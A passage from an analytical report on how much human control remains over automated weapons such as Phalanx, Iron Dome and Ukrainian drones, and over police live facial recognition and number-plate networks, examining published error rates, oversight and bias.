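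She uses it to argue that policy-makers assume more time for human judgement than a crew would have. Five seconds at that speed is about five kilometres of flight, which is too little time for anyone to sensibly review a launch. But she grants that an accidental launch in disputed waters could look like an attack on China. Automatic mode carries some risk of starting a war by mistake every hour the ship sails, while manual mode is risky only if someone attacks without warning. The peacetime setting is reasonable if surprise attacks are rare enough, but the paper gives no estimate of how rare they are.

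In Army AL&T's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and an expert on military robotics, calls the most automatic Aegis setting "full auto-special". He stresses that a supervising crew can switch it off at once. Doing so can prevent the next engagement or the remaining shots of the current one, but it has no effect on a missile that has already left the ship.

### Iron Dome predicts the point of impact

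Iron Dome, an Israeli system against short-range rockets, first predicts a rocket's path to determine whether it is worth intercepting. This is possible because a simple rocket has no steering, so once its motor burns out, its path depends almost entirely on its position, its speed and the air.

Suppose the radar sees a rocket at the top of its arc, 3,000 metres up, travelling horizontally at 300 metres per second. If one ignores the air, the rocket falls for

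√(2 × 3,000 / 9.81) = 24.7 seconds

and lands 300 × 24.7 = 7,400 metres further on. An error of 5 per cent in the speed would shift the predicted point by about 370 metres, which could be the distance between a field and a row of houses. The computer therefore has to keep measuring, and whoever draws the protected areas presumably adds a margin around them.

Iron Dome's battle management software marks in red any rocket that threatens a protected area. Within a few seconds, it works through more than 800 possible interceptions for each rocket, matching interceptors and launchers, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*. It respects no-fire zones and tries to avoid friendly aircraft and damage on the ground. It proposes the best solution and sends the operator a request to confirm it. After the operator confirms, the software chooses the moment of launch.

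Other descriptions leave the operator out. According to Army Technology's *Iron Dome*, the system calculates the point of impact, and a launch command follows if the threat is real. A reader could take this for a fully automatic weapon. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since a short summary may omit the operator's confirmation, but readers can learn little about who decides from a phrase such as "the system intercepts".

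In all of these accounts, the system can leave a rocket alone without anyone confirming the decision. *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a page by CSIS, another Washington think tank, explains that the system ignores rockets bound for open ground to save interceptors. A battery has three or four launchers with up to 20 interceptors each, so at most 80 are ready to fire. The saving is clearly worthwhile, but it depends on a map. If a farmer is working in a field marked as open ground, whoever drew the map has already decided that no interceptor will protect him.

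### Vehicle protection and armed sentry posts

Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, protects tanks from anti-tank rockets and missiles. Radar panels on the vehicle detect an incoming projectile, a computer works out whether it will hit, and if so a launcher fires a burst of small metal projectiles at it. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at an average of 200 metres per second arrives in half a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a flash of light, before making any judgement, so no one could approve each interception or veto it in time.

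The crew still decides whether to have a vehicle protection system on. Scharre includes these systems among those that a person turns on, supervises and can turn off. The decision matters because soldiers on foot may be standing beside the tank when the system fires. Once it is on, it normally operates automatically.

South Korea has tried out the SGR-A1, a sentry gun developed by a Samsung company, on its border with North Korea. Israel has put remote-controlled machine guns, Rafael's Sentry Tech, in towers along the Gaza boundary. Sensors detect a person, and a camera sends the image to a control room, where an operator decides whether to fire. Public accounts disagree about whether the SGR-A1 can also fire automatically, which Samsung has denied. According to the Israeli army, an operator decides on every shot fired from its towers.

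The reason to automate these guns would be tired or scarce guards rather than speed, since someone who walks 500 metres towards a post at 1.3 metres per second takes more than six minutes. The danger is much greater than with Trophy because the target is a person, not a rocket, and a person may be surrendering or may be a farmer who has lost his way. A designer might treat everyone in a closed border zone as an intruder, but that would include a defector walking south, who looks the same to a heat sensor.

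### Harpy and two inventories

Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead. It circles over an area until its sensor detects an air-defence radar, then dives at the radar and explodes. People choose where to send it and, presumably, which radar signals it should look for. After launch it operates without human input, and probably nobody can call it back.

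Harpy's target type is about as narrow as that of Phalanx, and radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles are plainly military. But Harpy's sensor detects only the radar's signal, which is the same whether the radar is next to a clinic or in a desert. A Phalanx crew at least knows what is around the ship, while the people who launch Harpy may not know where in its search area it will strike.

Bode and Watts (2023) examined this weapon and its successors in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*. They define a loitering munition as an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can use sensors to hover over targets, detect them and explode into them. They used open sources to catalogue 24 such weapons, which at least 16 states had acquired, and added case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

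Makers advertise most of these weapons as keeping a person in the loop, with an operator who authorises the strike, watches through a data link and can break off the attack if something changes. Harpy, the standard example of an autonomous weapon in service, is the exception, but Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether any army has fielded it in its autonomous mode.

Their main conclusion is nevertheless that sensor-based targeting appears to have reduced the operator's control and understanding of the situation, and that control over particular strikes may become "more nominal than meaningful". They are especially worried about weapons that operate over longer distances and for longer times, and about their use against people and in towns. Their conclusion is plausible, but the catalogue alone can't establish it. Brochures and press reports describe what an operator can do, while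 judging the quality of control requires evidence of what operators see and how often they break off an attack. Bode and Watts themselves call the limits of the data fundamental. They also recommend a binding treaty, and published the study in collaboration with Article 36, a group that campaigns for one.

In 2017 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published an earlier, broader inventory, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Boulanin and Verbruggen collected data on 381 military systems with some autonomous function, including unarmed ones, and found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences, by far the most common case. The inventory is useful as history, but it predates nearly everything that Ukraine and Russia have built since 2022. Neither inventory records how often anyone used an automatic mode.

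### Ukrainian drones

Most Ukrainian strike drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link. Russian jamming often breaks the link in the last stretch of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. With final guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, software locks on to that part of the image, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way, whether or not the link holds.

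CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that such guidance raises the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. CSIS summarises this as making a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but the ranges are consistent with anything from three and a half times (20 to 70) to eight times (10 to 80). The figures are estimates from people who build or buy the drones, and "success" can mean a hit within a reasonable radius of the target. A large improvement is still believable, because a drone without guidance usually misses if it loses its signal near the target.

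The software can lock on at about one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions, compared with 300 metres earlier. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers one kilometre in 36 seconds, so while the link to the drone works, the pilot has longer to intervene than the few seconds a ship's crew has. CSIS emphasises that operators can override the automatic functions, but the override travels over that same link. If jamming has cut it, which is the situation final guidance is meant for, the pilot can no longer stop the drone, even if a civilian car drives into the picture. A longer lock range therefore makes a hit more likely but also lengthens the time in which nobody may be able to intervene.

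Operators can learn to use these functions in 30 minutes to a day. This is a great advantage for an army short of trained pilots, but half an hour is hardly enough to learn how the recognition software fails. Such drones were still uncommon in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them that year, about one in 200 of the nearly two million drones it built.

Neither CSIS nor later reporting found drones in regular use that search for, choose and attack targets alone. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* bases the conclusion in its title on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. However, one of its sources says that both sides already have the capability but do not use it widely. Reports that Russia's V2U drone picks its own targets rest on testimony and recovered wreckage rather than published specifications.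 The disagreement is partly over whether a drone counts as a killer robot if it can do every step alone but its users normally keep one for themselves.

These weapons are weakest at recognising targets. A Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that when the army tested AI-assisted drones at the front, they often missed things a sharp-eyed pilot would have spotted. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, claims that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. The figure seems to be the model's own confidence score for each image, which can be high even when the model is wrong. Judging the claim would require knowing how often the model mistakes a bus or a Ukrainian vehicle for a Russian target.

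The Octopus interceptor, a Ukrainian drone that finds and destroys incoming Russian drones, has more autonomy but a simpler target. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes it as designed to follow rules that people set beforehand, without needing human approval for each interception. The piece argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The same argument has long been made for Phalanx, and it is a good one as long as only hostile drones fly in that part of the sky. Ukraine's own drones fly there too, and the piece doesn't explain how Octopus distinguishes them from Russian ones or what a supervisor can still stop after launch.

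### What the defensive systems have in common

The table sets out the published descriptions. Where these are silent, the entry is an inference and includes a word such as "probably".

| System | Permitted targets | What people set beforehand | What the operator can still stop | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx at sea | Missiles and fast aircraft; on newer versions also boats and helicopters | Operating mode, probably threat criteria | Automatic firing, by changing to manual mode | Available; no public figure on use |
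| Phalanx on land | Rockets and mortar shells | Threat zone | Each engagement, by withholding approval | Exceptional, if the 2009 account is typical |
| Aegis | Tracks that meet the crew's conditions | Doctrine statements | Launches, by means of the fire inhibit switch | Exceptional in peacetime |
| Iron Dome | Rockets on course for a protected area | Protected areas, no-fire zones | The launch, by refusing the request | Prediction and planning automatic; launch normally needs confirmation |
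| Trophy | Anti-tank rockets and missiles about to hit | Whether it is on | Later shots only, by switching it off | Normal |
| Sentry posts | People in a border zone | Guarded area | Each shot | Denied by the makers or armies |
| Harpy | Radars that are transmitting | Search area, probably radar types | Probably nothing after launch | The purpose of the design; use in service unclear |
| Ukrainian strike drones | The object the pilot picked | Recognition software | The final approach, while the link lasts | Normal for the final approach, on a minority of drones |
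| Octopus | Russian drones in flight | Rules of engagement | Unclear | The purpose of the design |

Phalanx, Aegis, Iron Dome and Trophy mostly fire at objects that radar can recognise by their movement and that are rarely harmless. They protect occupied places, such as a ship, a base or a tank, so someone who knows the surroundings is close to the off switch and will suffer if the weapon fails. The firing is short. Radars may run day and night, but a crew can reserve automatic fire for the minutes when it expects an attack.

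Weapons that fly off to find or follow a target meet only some of these conditions. Harpy, which is decades old, attacks only a narrow type of target, but it flies away from the manned site and may search for a long time before it strikes. A strike drone with final guidance flies on its own only briefly and toward a target that a person chose, but its software must recognise vehicles or people on the ground, which look like many harmless things. Octopus stays close to the old model, except that the weapon itself flies out to meet its target. If engineers added automatic search to the strike drone, it would meet none of the conditions.

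Scharre compares an unsupervised hunting weapon to an Aegis ship that its crew has set to full automatic, turned towards enemy territory and abandoned. The comparison fits a weapon that roams for hours better than one that flies by itself for half a minute.

Another risk arises when many weapons run the same software. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) argues that thousands of soldiers will hardly ever make the same mistake in the same way, but a fault in shared software can recur in every weapon that meets the same situation. If 1,000 pilots each had a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a certain ambulance for a troop carrier, about ten would do so. If 1,000 drones ran one model with a 1 per cent chance of containing that flaw, the expected number would also be ten, but there would be a 99 per cent chance that none made the mistake and a 1 per cent chance that all of them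 did. Tests may well miss the flaw, and the average hides the possibility that every drone fails. Operators who check each target prevent this repetition, provided that they really look.

### What adapts

These weapons adapt by feedback control during an engagement, and the correction ends with the shot. Phalanx corrects its aim, and L'Orient Today reports that Iron Dome's interceptors use radar data to change course in flight.

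People change the rules between engagements. An Aegis crew can enter new doctrine by hand, and the Navy replaces the software in numbered versions, which is a slow process. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported that a destroyer with one of these versions, Baseline 10.0, took part in a live-fire test in March 2024, and that the Navy expected to keep assessing that version until fiscal year 2028.

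Ukrainian companies work much faster. According to CSIS, they train small models on small datasets because such models fit on cheap chips and the companies can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes camouflage or decoys. Euromaidan Press reports that after a Ukrainian drone attack on its airfields, Russia put different paint and tyres on its aircraft to confuse recognition software. A model gets worse if nobody updates it, but each update may also introduce errors, and a company that delivers one within weeks has little time to test it. The public accounts don't describe what tests a retrained model has to pass before it flies.

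No document cited here describes a weapon that retrains itself while deployed. The closest claim comes from Lancelot's founder, who said his model was "learning with every mission flown". He was describing the model's next iteration, so he most likely meant that his company collects recordings and trains a new version from them. Bode and Watts found references to AI of any kind for only two of the 24 munitions they studied, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2.

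There are practical reasons to believe that the gap is real and not just a result of secrecy. Developers train a model in a data centre and then compress it to fit on a small board, which has enough power to run the model but little to train it. A drone that explodes on its target also destroys whatever it has learned. In the United States there is a legal obstacle as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates. A weapon that kept changing in this way would therefore need repeated testing. These reasons do not rule out a secret project, or a reusable weapon such as a gun turret, which could keep what it learned.

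### What manuals and makers leave out

Makers describe autonomy in whatever way suits the customer. The Phalanx brochure presents complete autonomy as an advantage, while makers of loitering munitions stress the person in the loop. Both descriptions can be accurate, but only about what a buyer could do with the weapon. Phalanx also has a manual mode, which the brochure's main claim leaves out, and the operator of a loitering munition can't use its data link to break off an attack if the enemy has jammed the signal.

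Even a complete official manual would not show what a given ship had authorised its combat system to do at a given time. The Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires manuals to describe what the system can and cannot do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation, so that a crew can develop its own doctrine. They must also explain how a crew inserts that doctrine to adjust the automated reactions. Each crew or its commanders settle the doctrine itself, including the distances and speeds at which their ship will fire.

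These documents do not report how many hours crews spend in automatic mode, how often operators refuse a proposed shot, or how many of those refusals were right. The description of Iron Dome would be the same whether an operator confirmed every request or rejected one in ten. The armed forces could count confirmations and refusals, since the software that sends the request could also record the answer.

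## Live facial recognition: what police figures, tests and observers show

Police forces that use live facial recognition publish some of the counts that armed forces do not. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log kept by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), gives the number of faces, alerts, known errors and arrests for each deployment. Readers can use it to work out how often an alert turned out to be wrong, but not how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. It also contains little about how carefully officers checked the alerts.

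### One deployment, step by step

On 23 April 2026 the Met ran its cameras outside Tottenham Court Road station in central London for six and a half hours. A senior officer has to authorise each use beforehand. In Western Australia, where police ran a five-month trial in 2026, the officer must be a superintendent or higher, and considers whether the use is necessary and proportionate, why the place is suitable and which categories of people to look for, according to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026).

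The watchlist at Tottenham Court Road held 17,905 people. The Met compiles its lists mainly from custody photographs because images from street cameras are not accurate enough, according to Aaj News' *Police expand live facial recognition use across London streets* (2026). British forces put a list together before a deployment and typically discard it afterwards, according to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*. No officer could consider 17,905 people individually for a single day's deployment, so officers presumably choose categories of people rather than names. Location also seems to make little difference to the list, since on the same day the Met used one of 17,892 people in Hayes, on the western edge of London.

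Once the cameras are on, software finds each face in the video and turns it into a template, a series of numbers that describes the face. It then scores the template against every template on the list. Nobody decides anything during these steps. Makers rarely publish their scoring formulas, but a common method multiplies the matching numbers of two templates and adds up the results. Suppose a template had only two numbers instead of hundreds. A passer-by with the template (0.6, 0.8) and a custody photograph with (0.8, 0.6) would score

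0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

The passer-by would score 0.6 against a second photograph with (1, 0). The Met's threshold that day was 0.64, so only the first photograph would produce an alert. A score of 0.64 doesn't mean the match is 64 per cent likely to be right. Only a test can establish how often pairs above the threshold show different people.

The cameras captured an estimated 55,970 faces, or about 2.4 a second. With 17,905 people on the list, the system made roughly a billion comparisons. The threshold, which people had set beforehand, reduced these to 14 alerts, about one every 28 minutes.

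After an alert, people make the decisions again, starting with an officer who compares the two pictures. In Western Australia, officers also consider the score and conditions such as lighting, and an alert alone is not grounds for arrest. Officers on the street then decide whether to approach the person and what to do next. At Tottenham Court Road, they made three arrests, took other action in five cases and none in four. The Met classed the remaining two alerts as true but "unconfirmed", presumably because nobody established who those people were.

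The software automatically deletes everyone else's templates, but this does not remove every picture of them. The British Transport Police, which polices the railways, deletes alert images within 24 hours but keeps ordinary camera footage for 31 days, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

### One set of errors, two rates

In the year to September 2025 the Met scanned more than three million faces and counted ten false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which announced the force's latest annual report, gives this as a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, adds that there were 203 deployments and 2,077 alerts. The same ten errors therefore produce two rates:

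10 / 3,000,000 = 0.0003 per cent of faces

10 / 2,077 = 0.48 per cent of alerts.

The first rate, about one in 300,000, is a passer-by's risk of causing a false alert. The second, about one in 208, is the chance that an alert an officer has just received is false. Both are correct, but police announcements use the first, which is some 1,400 times smaller. That rate would be small even for a fairly poor system, because hardly anyone on the street looks enough like a person on the list to trigger an alert.

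The railway police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations between February and July 2026 and received a single alert, which was false. Their false alert rate was lower than the Met's as a share of faces scanned, but 100% as a share of alerts.

| Force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests | Faces per false alert | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
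| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 962 | about 300,000 | 0.48% |
| Met, January to August 2026 | 3,998,060 | 2,372 | 13 | 1,230 | about 308,000 | 0.55% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 122 | about 153,000 | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | about 500,000 | 100% |

The second row adds up 240 entries in the Met's log. A few entries contain errors, such as outcomes that don't match the number of alerts, but these are too small to change the rates. The roughly 37 unconfirmed alerts in those eight months matter more, because the Met counts them as correct. If every one was wrong, the false share would rise to 2.1 per cent, which would not change the overall result. Microsoft measures its automatic containment by the share of hits that are real. By that measure, London's alerts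 would score between 98 and 99.5 per cent.

False alerts were twice as frequent per face in Western Australia as in London, although Western Australia's watchlist had only around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. A shorter list should produce fewer errors, since each face has fewer chances of resembling someone on it. A lower threshold could explain the difference, although the force calls its threshold "conservative". The position of the cameras could also explain it, and nine errors are a small sample.

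Early reports made the trial look more productive than it was. Mould (2026), in *Facial recognition trial targets Swan*, reported 131,478 faces, 33 alerts and 18 apprehensions in the first week alone. About 55 per cent of that week's alerts led to an apprehension, compared with 42 per cent over the whole trial.

### What happens after a correct alert

Statewatch's *England* (2026), an article by a civil liberties group, reports that 1.7 million scans in London led to 44 arrests in the first four months of 2026. The Met's log contradicts this, with 112 arrests in January alone. Its running total passed 1.7 million faces on 17 April, and by then it had recorded 444 arrests, so the article's figure of 44 is probably missing a digit. For the full four months, the log's entries add up to 1.94 million faces and 505 arrests.

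The force's other statements also rule out the lower figure. By the end of October 2025, it had reported more than 1,400 arrests since the start of 2024. In April 2026, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* put the total above 2,100. Outsiders can't check each arrest, but the Met's own figures are consistent with one another.

In one case, reporters' observations support the log. On the Monday in spring 2026 when officers in Victoria questioned a man and let him go, reporters also saw them handcuff a second man. The Met told the reporters that this deployment and another in Tottenham had led to six arrests. The log entries for Monday 11 May show one arrest in Victoria and five in Tottenham. They also show three alerts in Victoria, all correct, two of which led to no action. The alert for the man whom officers released was therefore probably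 recorded as correct.

Correct alerts often don't lead to an arrest. In January 2026 the Met had 200 alerts, only two of them false. Officers made 112 arrests, took other action in 23 cases and took no action in 65. Many people on watchlists are not wanted for arrest. Some are under court orders, and officers check whether they are complying. In Western Australia the alerts led officers to 146 registered sex offenders, more than the number of people they arrested. Critics are right that most of the people flagged in the Met's 2025 report were not wanted for arrest, but this doesn't mean that the software misidentified them.

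Statewatch, quoting figures from the Guardian, reports that Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or one for every 18,800 faces. The Met made one for every 3,250 in the first eight months of 2026. The totals alone can't show how much of the difference comes from the forces' software, the length of their watchlists, the places they choose to scan or the number of wanted people living nearby.

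### Accuracy tests and the threshold

Police operating figures leave out people on the watchlist whom the software failed to recognise, because the police do not know they were there. A test can measure how often this happens by adding volunteers' photographs to the watchlist and having the volunteers walk past the cameras.

The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's national institute for measurement, tested the algorithm the Met and South Wales Police use. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers who were on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, it raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. At that rate, the four million faces the Met scanned between January and August 2026 would have produced about 670 false alerts. The Met had 13, with a longer watchlist but a higher threshold of 0.64. The threshold may not explain the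 whole gap, because test and street conditions differ, but small changes to it have large effects.

The threshold also affects whom the system misidentifies. Below 0.6, the laboratory found significantly more false alerts for Black people than for white or Asian people. At 0.6 and above, the differences were not statistically significant. On this basis, the Met describes its system as "accurate and balanced" at the thresholds it uses. That slightly overstates the evidence, since a test with very few errors can hardly detect a difference between groups.

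The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people who set off false alerts in the year to September 2025 were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If errors were equally likely for everyone, the chance of eight or more out of ten being Black would be about 5 per cent if half the passers-by were Black, and about 1 per cent if 40 per cent were. In the 2021 census 13.5 per cent of Londoners were Black, and although the share is higher in places such as Croydon and Brixton, where the Met often deploys the cameras, chance alone is a doubtful explanation.

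The imbalance also does not prove that the algorithm is biased. A false alert requires someone on the watchlist who looks similar to the passer-by, so a list with many Black people will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software treats every face alike. To separate the two explanations, the Met would have to publish the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and estimate that of the crowds.

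### Why Essex stopped

Essex Police paused its use of facial recognition cameras after University of Cambridge researchers tested them and found a different kind of imbalance. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, made the pause public.

The researchers had 188 volunteers walk past the cameras during a real deployment. Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reported that the software correctly identified only around half of those on the watchlist. It was significantly more likely to identify Black volunteers than others. Particle.news' *Essex Police Pause Live Facial Recognition After Bias Findings* adds that it identified men more often than women and false alerts were extremely rare.

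The bias therefore lay in the rate of correct matches. Suppose 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted white people walk past, and the software recognises 60 of the first group and 45 of the second. No innocent person is worse off, but a wanted white person is more likely to get away. Over many deployments, the police would arrest proportionately more Black people for the same conduct. An officer who checks each alert can't correct this, because those alerts are all correct and the software produces none for the people it misses.

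The result also affects how to interpret the arrest figures. If the volunteers were typical, about as many people on the Essex watchlist passed the cameras without setting off an alert as set one off.

Two academic reviews commissioned by Essex Police reached different conclusions about bias. The force revised its policies and worked with the software's supplier on an update, which it believes has corrected the problem. By 20 March 2026 it was ready to resume using live facial recognition, according to *BBC* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology.

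Big Brother Watch accuses the force of accepting the supplier's claims without checking them and using a system it had not tested. The equality assessment that Essex Police (2026) published in February gives this some support. It lists results from a July 2022 US government test as evidence for the purchase, and the supplier had provided those results. It also lists the Cambridge experiment and an internal review of a false alert in October 2024, so the force did look for problems later. But the cameras had scanned more than two million faces by the time the experiment exposed the imbalance.

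### How officers treat an alert

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published the fullest account of officers' checks in July 2019, when the software was much worse. They had watched six of the Met's trial deployments in 2018 and 2019. Of the 42 alerts the researchers could analyse, officers dismissed 16 as not credible. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd and stopped 22. The software had misidentified 14 of those 22 and correctly identified eight.

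Officers rejected more than a third of the alerts, so the check had some effect. But most of the alerts they believed and could follow up were wrong. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone rather than a suggestion to examine first.

The share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025, according to the South West Londoner. The 2020 figure may rest on very few cases, since seven errors in eight alerts would produce it, but the 2019 observations also point to a large improvement.

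It is less certain that the officers' checks have improved. In the year to September 2025, ten people were wrongly flagged. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. Officers therefore caught at most four of the ten errors when they first looked at the pictures, since they may have lost sight of someone they did not stop. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion. The Cambridge experiment measured only what the software recognised, so it does not show how officers judged its alerts.

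When the software is accurate, officers also get little practice at spotting its mistakes. The Met had 13 known false alerts in 240 deployments, so an officer who worked at one deployment a week would see one about every four months. An officer who accepted every alert without checking it would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

The consequences of a false match depend on how readily officers accept evidence against it. In February 2024 the cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents, according to the South West Londoner. He then joined Big Brother Watch in a court challenge to the Met's policy, which the High Court rejected in April 2026. The Met says that nobody has been arrested because of a false alert,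 but Thompson's case shows that a false alert can still lead to a long and unpleasant stop.

### New Orleans: alerts straight to officers' phones

In London, live facial recognition runs from a van that leaves after some hours, and an alert goes first to an officer assigned to the operation. New Orleans lacked most of these limits. Project NOLA, a private non-profit, runs more than 200 cameras there. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025), which summarised a Washington Post investigation, reports that the network's software scanned the streets for wanted people and sent possible matches to police officers' phones through an app in real time. Police had used information from the network for at least two years.

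According to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, the police had no contract with Project NOLA, and officers dealt with it through their personal phones. ALT 92.3 reported that police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick discovered that some of her officers had downloaded the app. As in London, an officer who received an alert could still decide whether to act on it. But there was no advance authorisation from someone in the police who would choose the place, the hours and the list, and be accountable for those choices.

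Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the investigation appeared, because they might violate a city ordinance. The ACLU's Louisiana branch says they did violate it, because the ordinance allowed some facial recognition but not live recognition by an outside organisation. A proposed ordinance would have permitted live use, but its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025 for further study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). In December, Michigan Public (2025) quoted Kirkpatrick as still refusing real-time alerts until she knew they were legal.

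The pause stopped police from receiving alerts automatically, but Project NOLA, a private organisation, kept its cameras on and could continue to search the faces of everyone in the street. Its head, Bryan Lagarde, argues that pausing the alerts delays police and could lead to deaths. When ten inmates escaped from a local jail in May 2025, Project NOLA's system identified two of them in the French Quarter within minutes, and police soon caught both, according to the Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value* (2025). These captures show what such a network can do, but not how often its alerts were wrong.

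### The police case and the critics' case

Police defend the cameras mainly by citing people they have caught. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, the Met's cameras identified a man whom the courts had wanted since October 2015 for harassing a woman. Ordinary methods had failed to find him for nearly ten years and seem very unlikely to have found him that week. The Met's lead for facial recognition, Lindsey Chiswick, also cites a convicted paedophile whom officers stopped while he was walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl. The Met reports that about 80 per cent of Londoners support its use of the cameras.

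It is not known how many of the other arrests police would have made anyway, or how the technology affects crime. For six months from October 2025, the Metropolitan Police used cameras fixed to lamp posts and other structures in Croydon, south London, instead of a van. The Met's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports 173 arrests and a 10.5 per cent fall in local crime compared with the same months a year earlier. But crime may have fallen for other reasons, and the comparison includes no similar area without cameras. Big Brother Watch cites a Cambridge study that found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments in Essex. Statewatch says the Met had not released its full evaluation of the pilot. The Met's annual report, promised for about October 2026, had still not appeared when Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police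 facial recognition guardrails and oversight* covered the government's proposals for a new law.

Garbett (2026) complains in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the Met does not disclose the true cost of its deployments, though it says the cameras let it do more for public safety than it otherwise could. The complaint is fair, and the railway trial shows why the figure matters, since it cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time without producing one arrest from an alert.

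The critics' other main objection, made by Statewatch, is that police check the identity of everyone in a place without suspecting any of them, and that this may change how people behave in public. Statewatch concedes that arguments about inaccuracy will probably become less convincing as the software improves. In May 2026 the Met used the cameras for the first time around a protest, an anti-immigration march in central London. It said it had intelligence about a possible threat from someone attending, and it placed the cameras on the approaches rather than the route. This placement would have done little for someone who wished to march without passing a camera, and a lower error rate would not have helped either.

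In Croydon, officers switched on fixed cameras for 24 operations over six months. They made 173 arrests, at a rate of one every 35 minutes, which implies about 101 hours of use, or roughly 2 per cent of the period. Unlike a van, which has to leave at the end of its shift, a camera on a lamp post can run for as long as the police choose. The Met now plans fixed cameras in the West End and Soho.

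## Plate readers, gunshot sensors, video analysis and border towers: what outside evaluations found

Number-plate cameras on American roads, gunshot-detection microphones and surveillance towers on the US border run all day and night, unlike Croydon's fixed face cameras. City auditors, an official French committee, journalists and campaigners have examined several such systems. Some read search logs or contracts, and others visited control rooms. Researchers who studied Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, had little more to work with than a copy of a phone app.

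### Number-plate networks

Flock Safety, a US company, supplies police with roadside cameras that record every passing vehicle. The record includes the plate, make and model, according to EFF, a digital-rights organisation. Software compares each plate with a "hot list", a watchlist that might include the plates of stolen cars. If it finds a match, it alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the car. The network also stores the sightings, so police can later look up where a car has been.

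An alert can be wrong because the software misread the plate, for example by taking a B for an 8. An officer can catch that error by comparing the photograph with the alert. But the plate may also be on the list by mistake, perhaps because nobody removed a stolen car after its owner got it back. The photograph then matches the alert, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake. Watford, a reporter for the news service Stateline, writes that inaccurate plate information has contributed to wrongful stops, arrests and detentions. A list of such cases by the Institute for Justice (2026), a legal campaign group, includes one from Lexington, Kentucky, where police came to an innocent couple's home in the middle of the night with guns drawn.

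Such mistakes can add up in Texas, which has at least 13,000 Flock cameras, according to an estimate by the activist group DeFlock that The Texas Tribune cites. If each camera read 5,000 plates a day, and one reading in a million wrongly matched the hot list, police in the state would receive

13,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 65 false alerts a day.

The number of readings and the error rate are both invented. Auditors have looked more at who searches the stored records than at how often the alerts are right.

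A police force can open its records to other agencies through a setting, and their searches then run without anyone approving them. In July 2025 Berkeley's police audited their own data and found that outside agencies had searched it with the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of the federal immigration and border agencies. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a civilian oversight body, says Flock's statewide search tool made this possible. The board also reports that the police chief of Mountain View, another Californian city, lost confidence in Flock and shut down all 30 cameras in February 2026. In Illinois, state auditors found that Flock had broken state law by giving the border agency access to plate data. After earlier audits in that state, Flock Safety (2025) had said it had already taken decisive steps. KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal,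 out-of-state agencies* reports that San Francisco's police counted 300 uses of their data on behalf of such agencies, in violation of state law.

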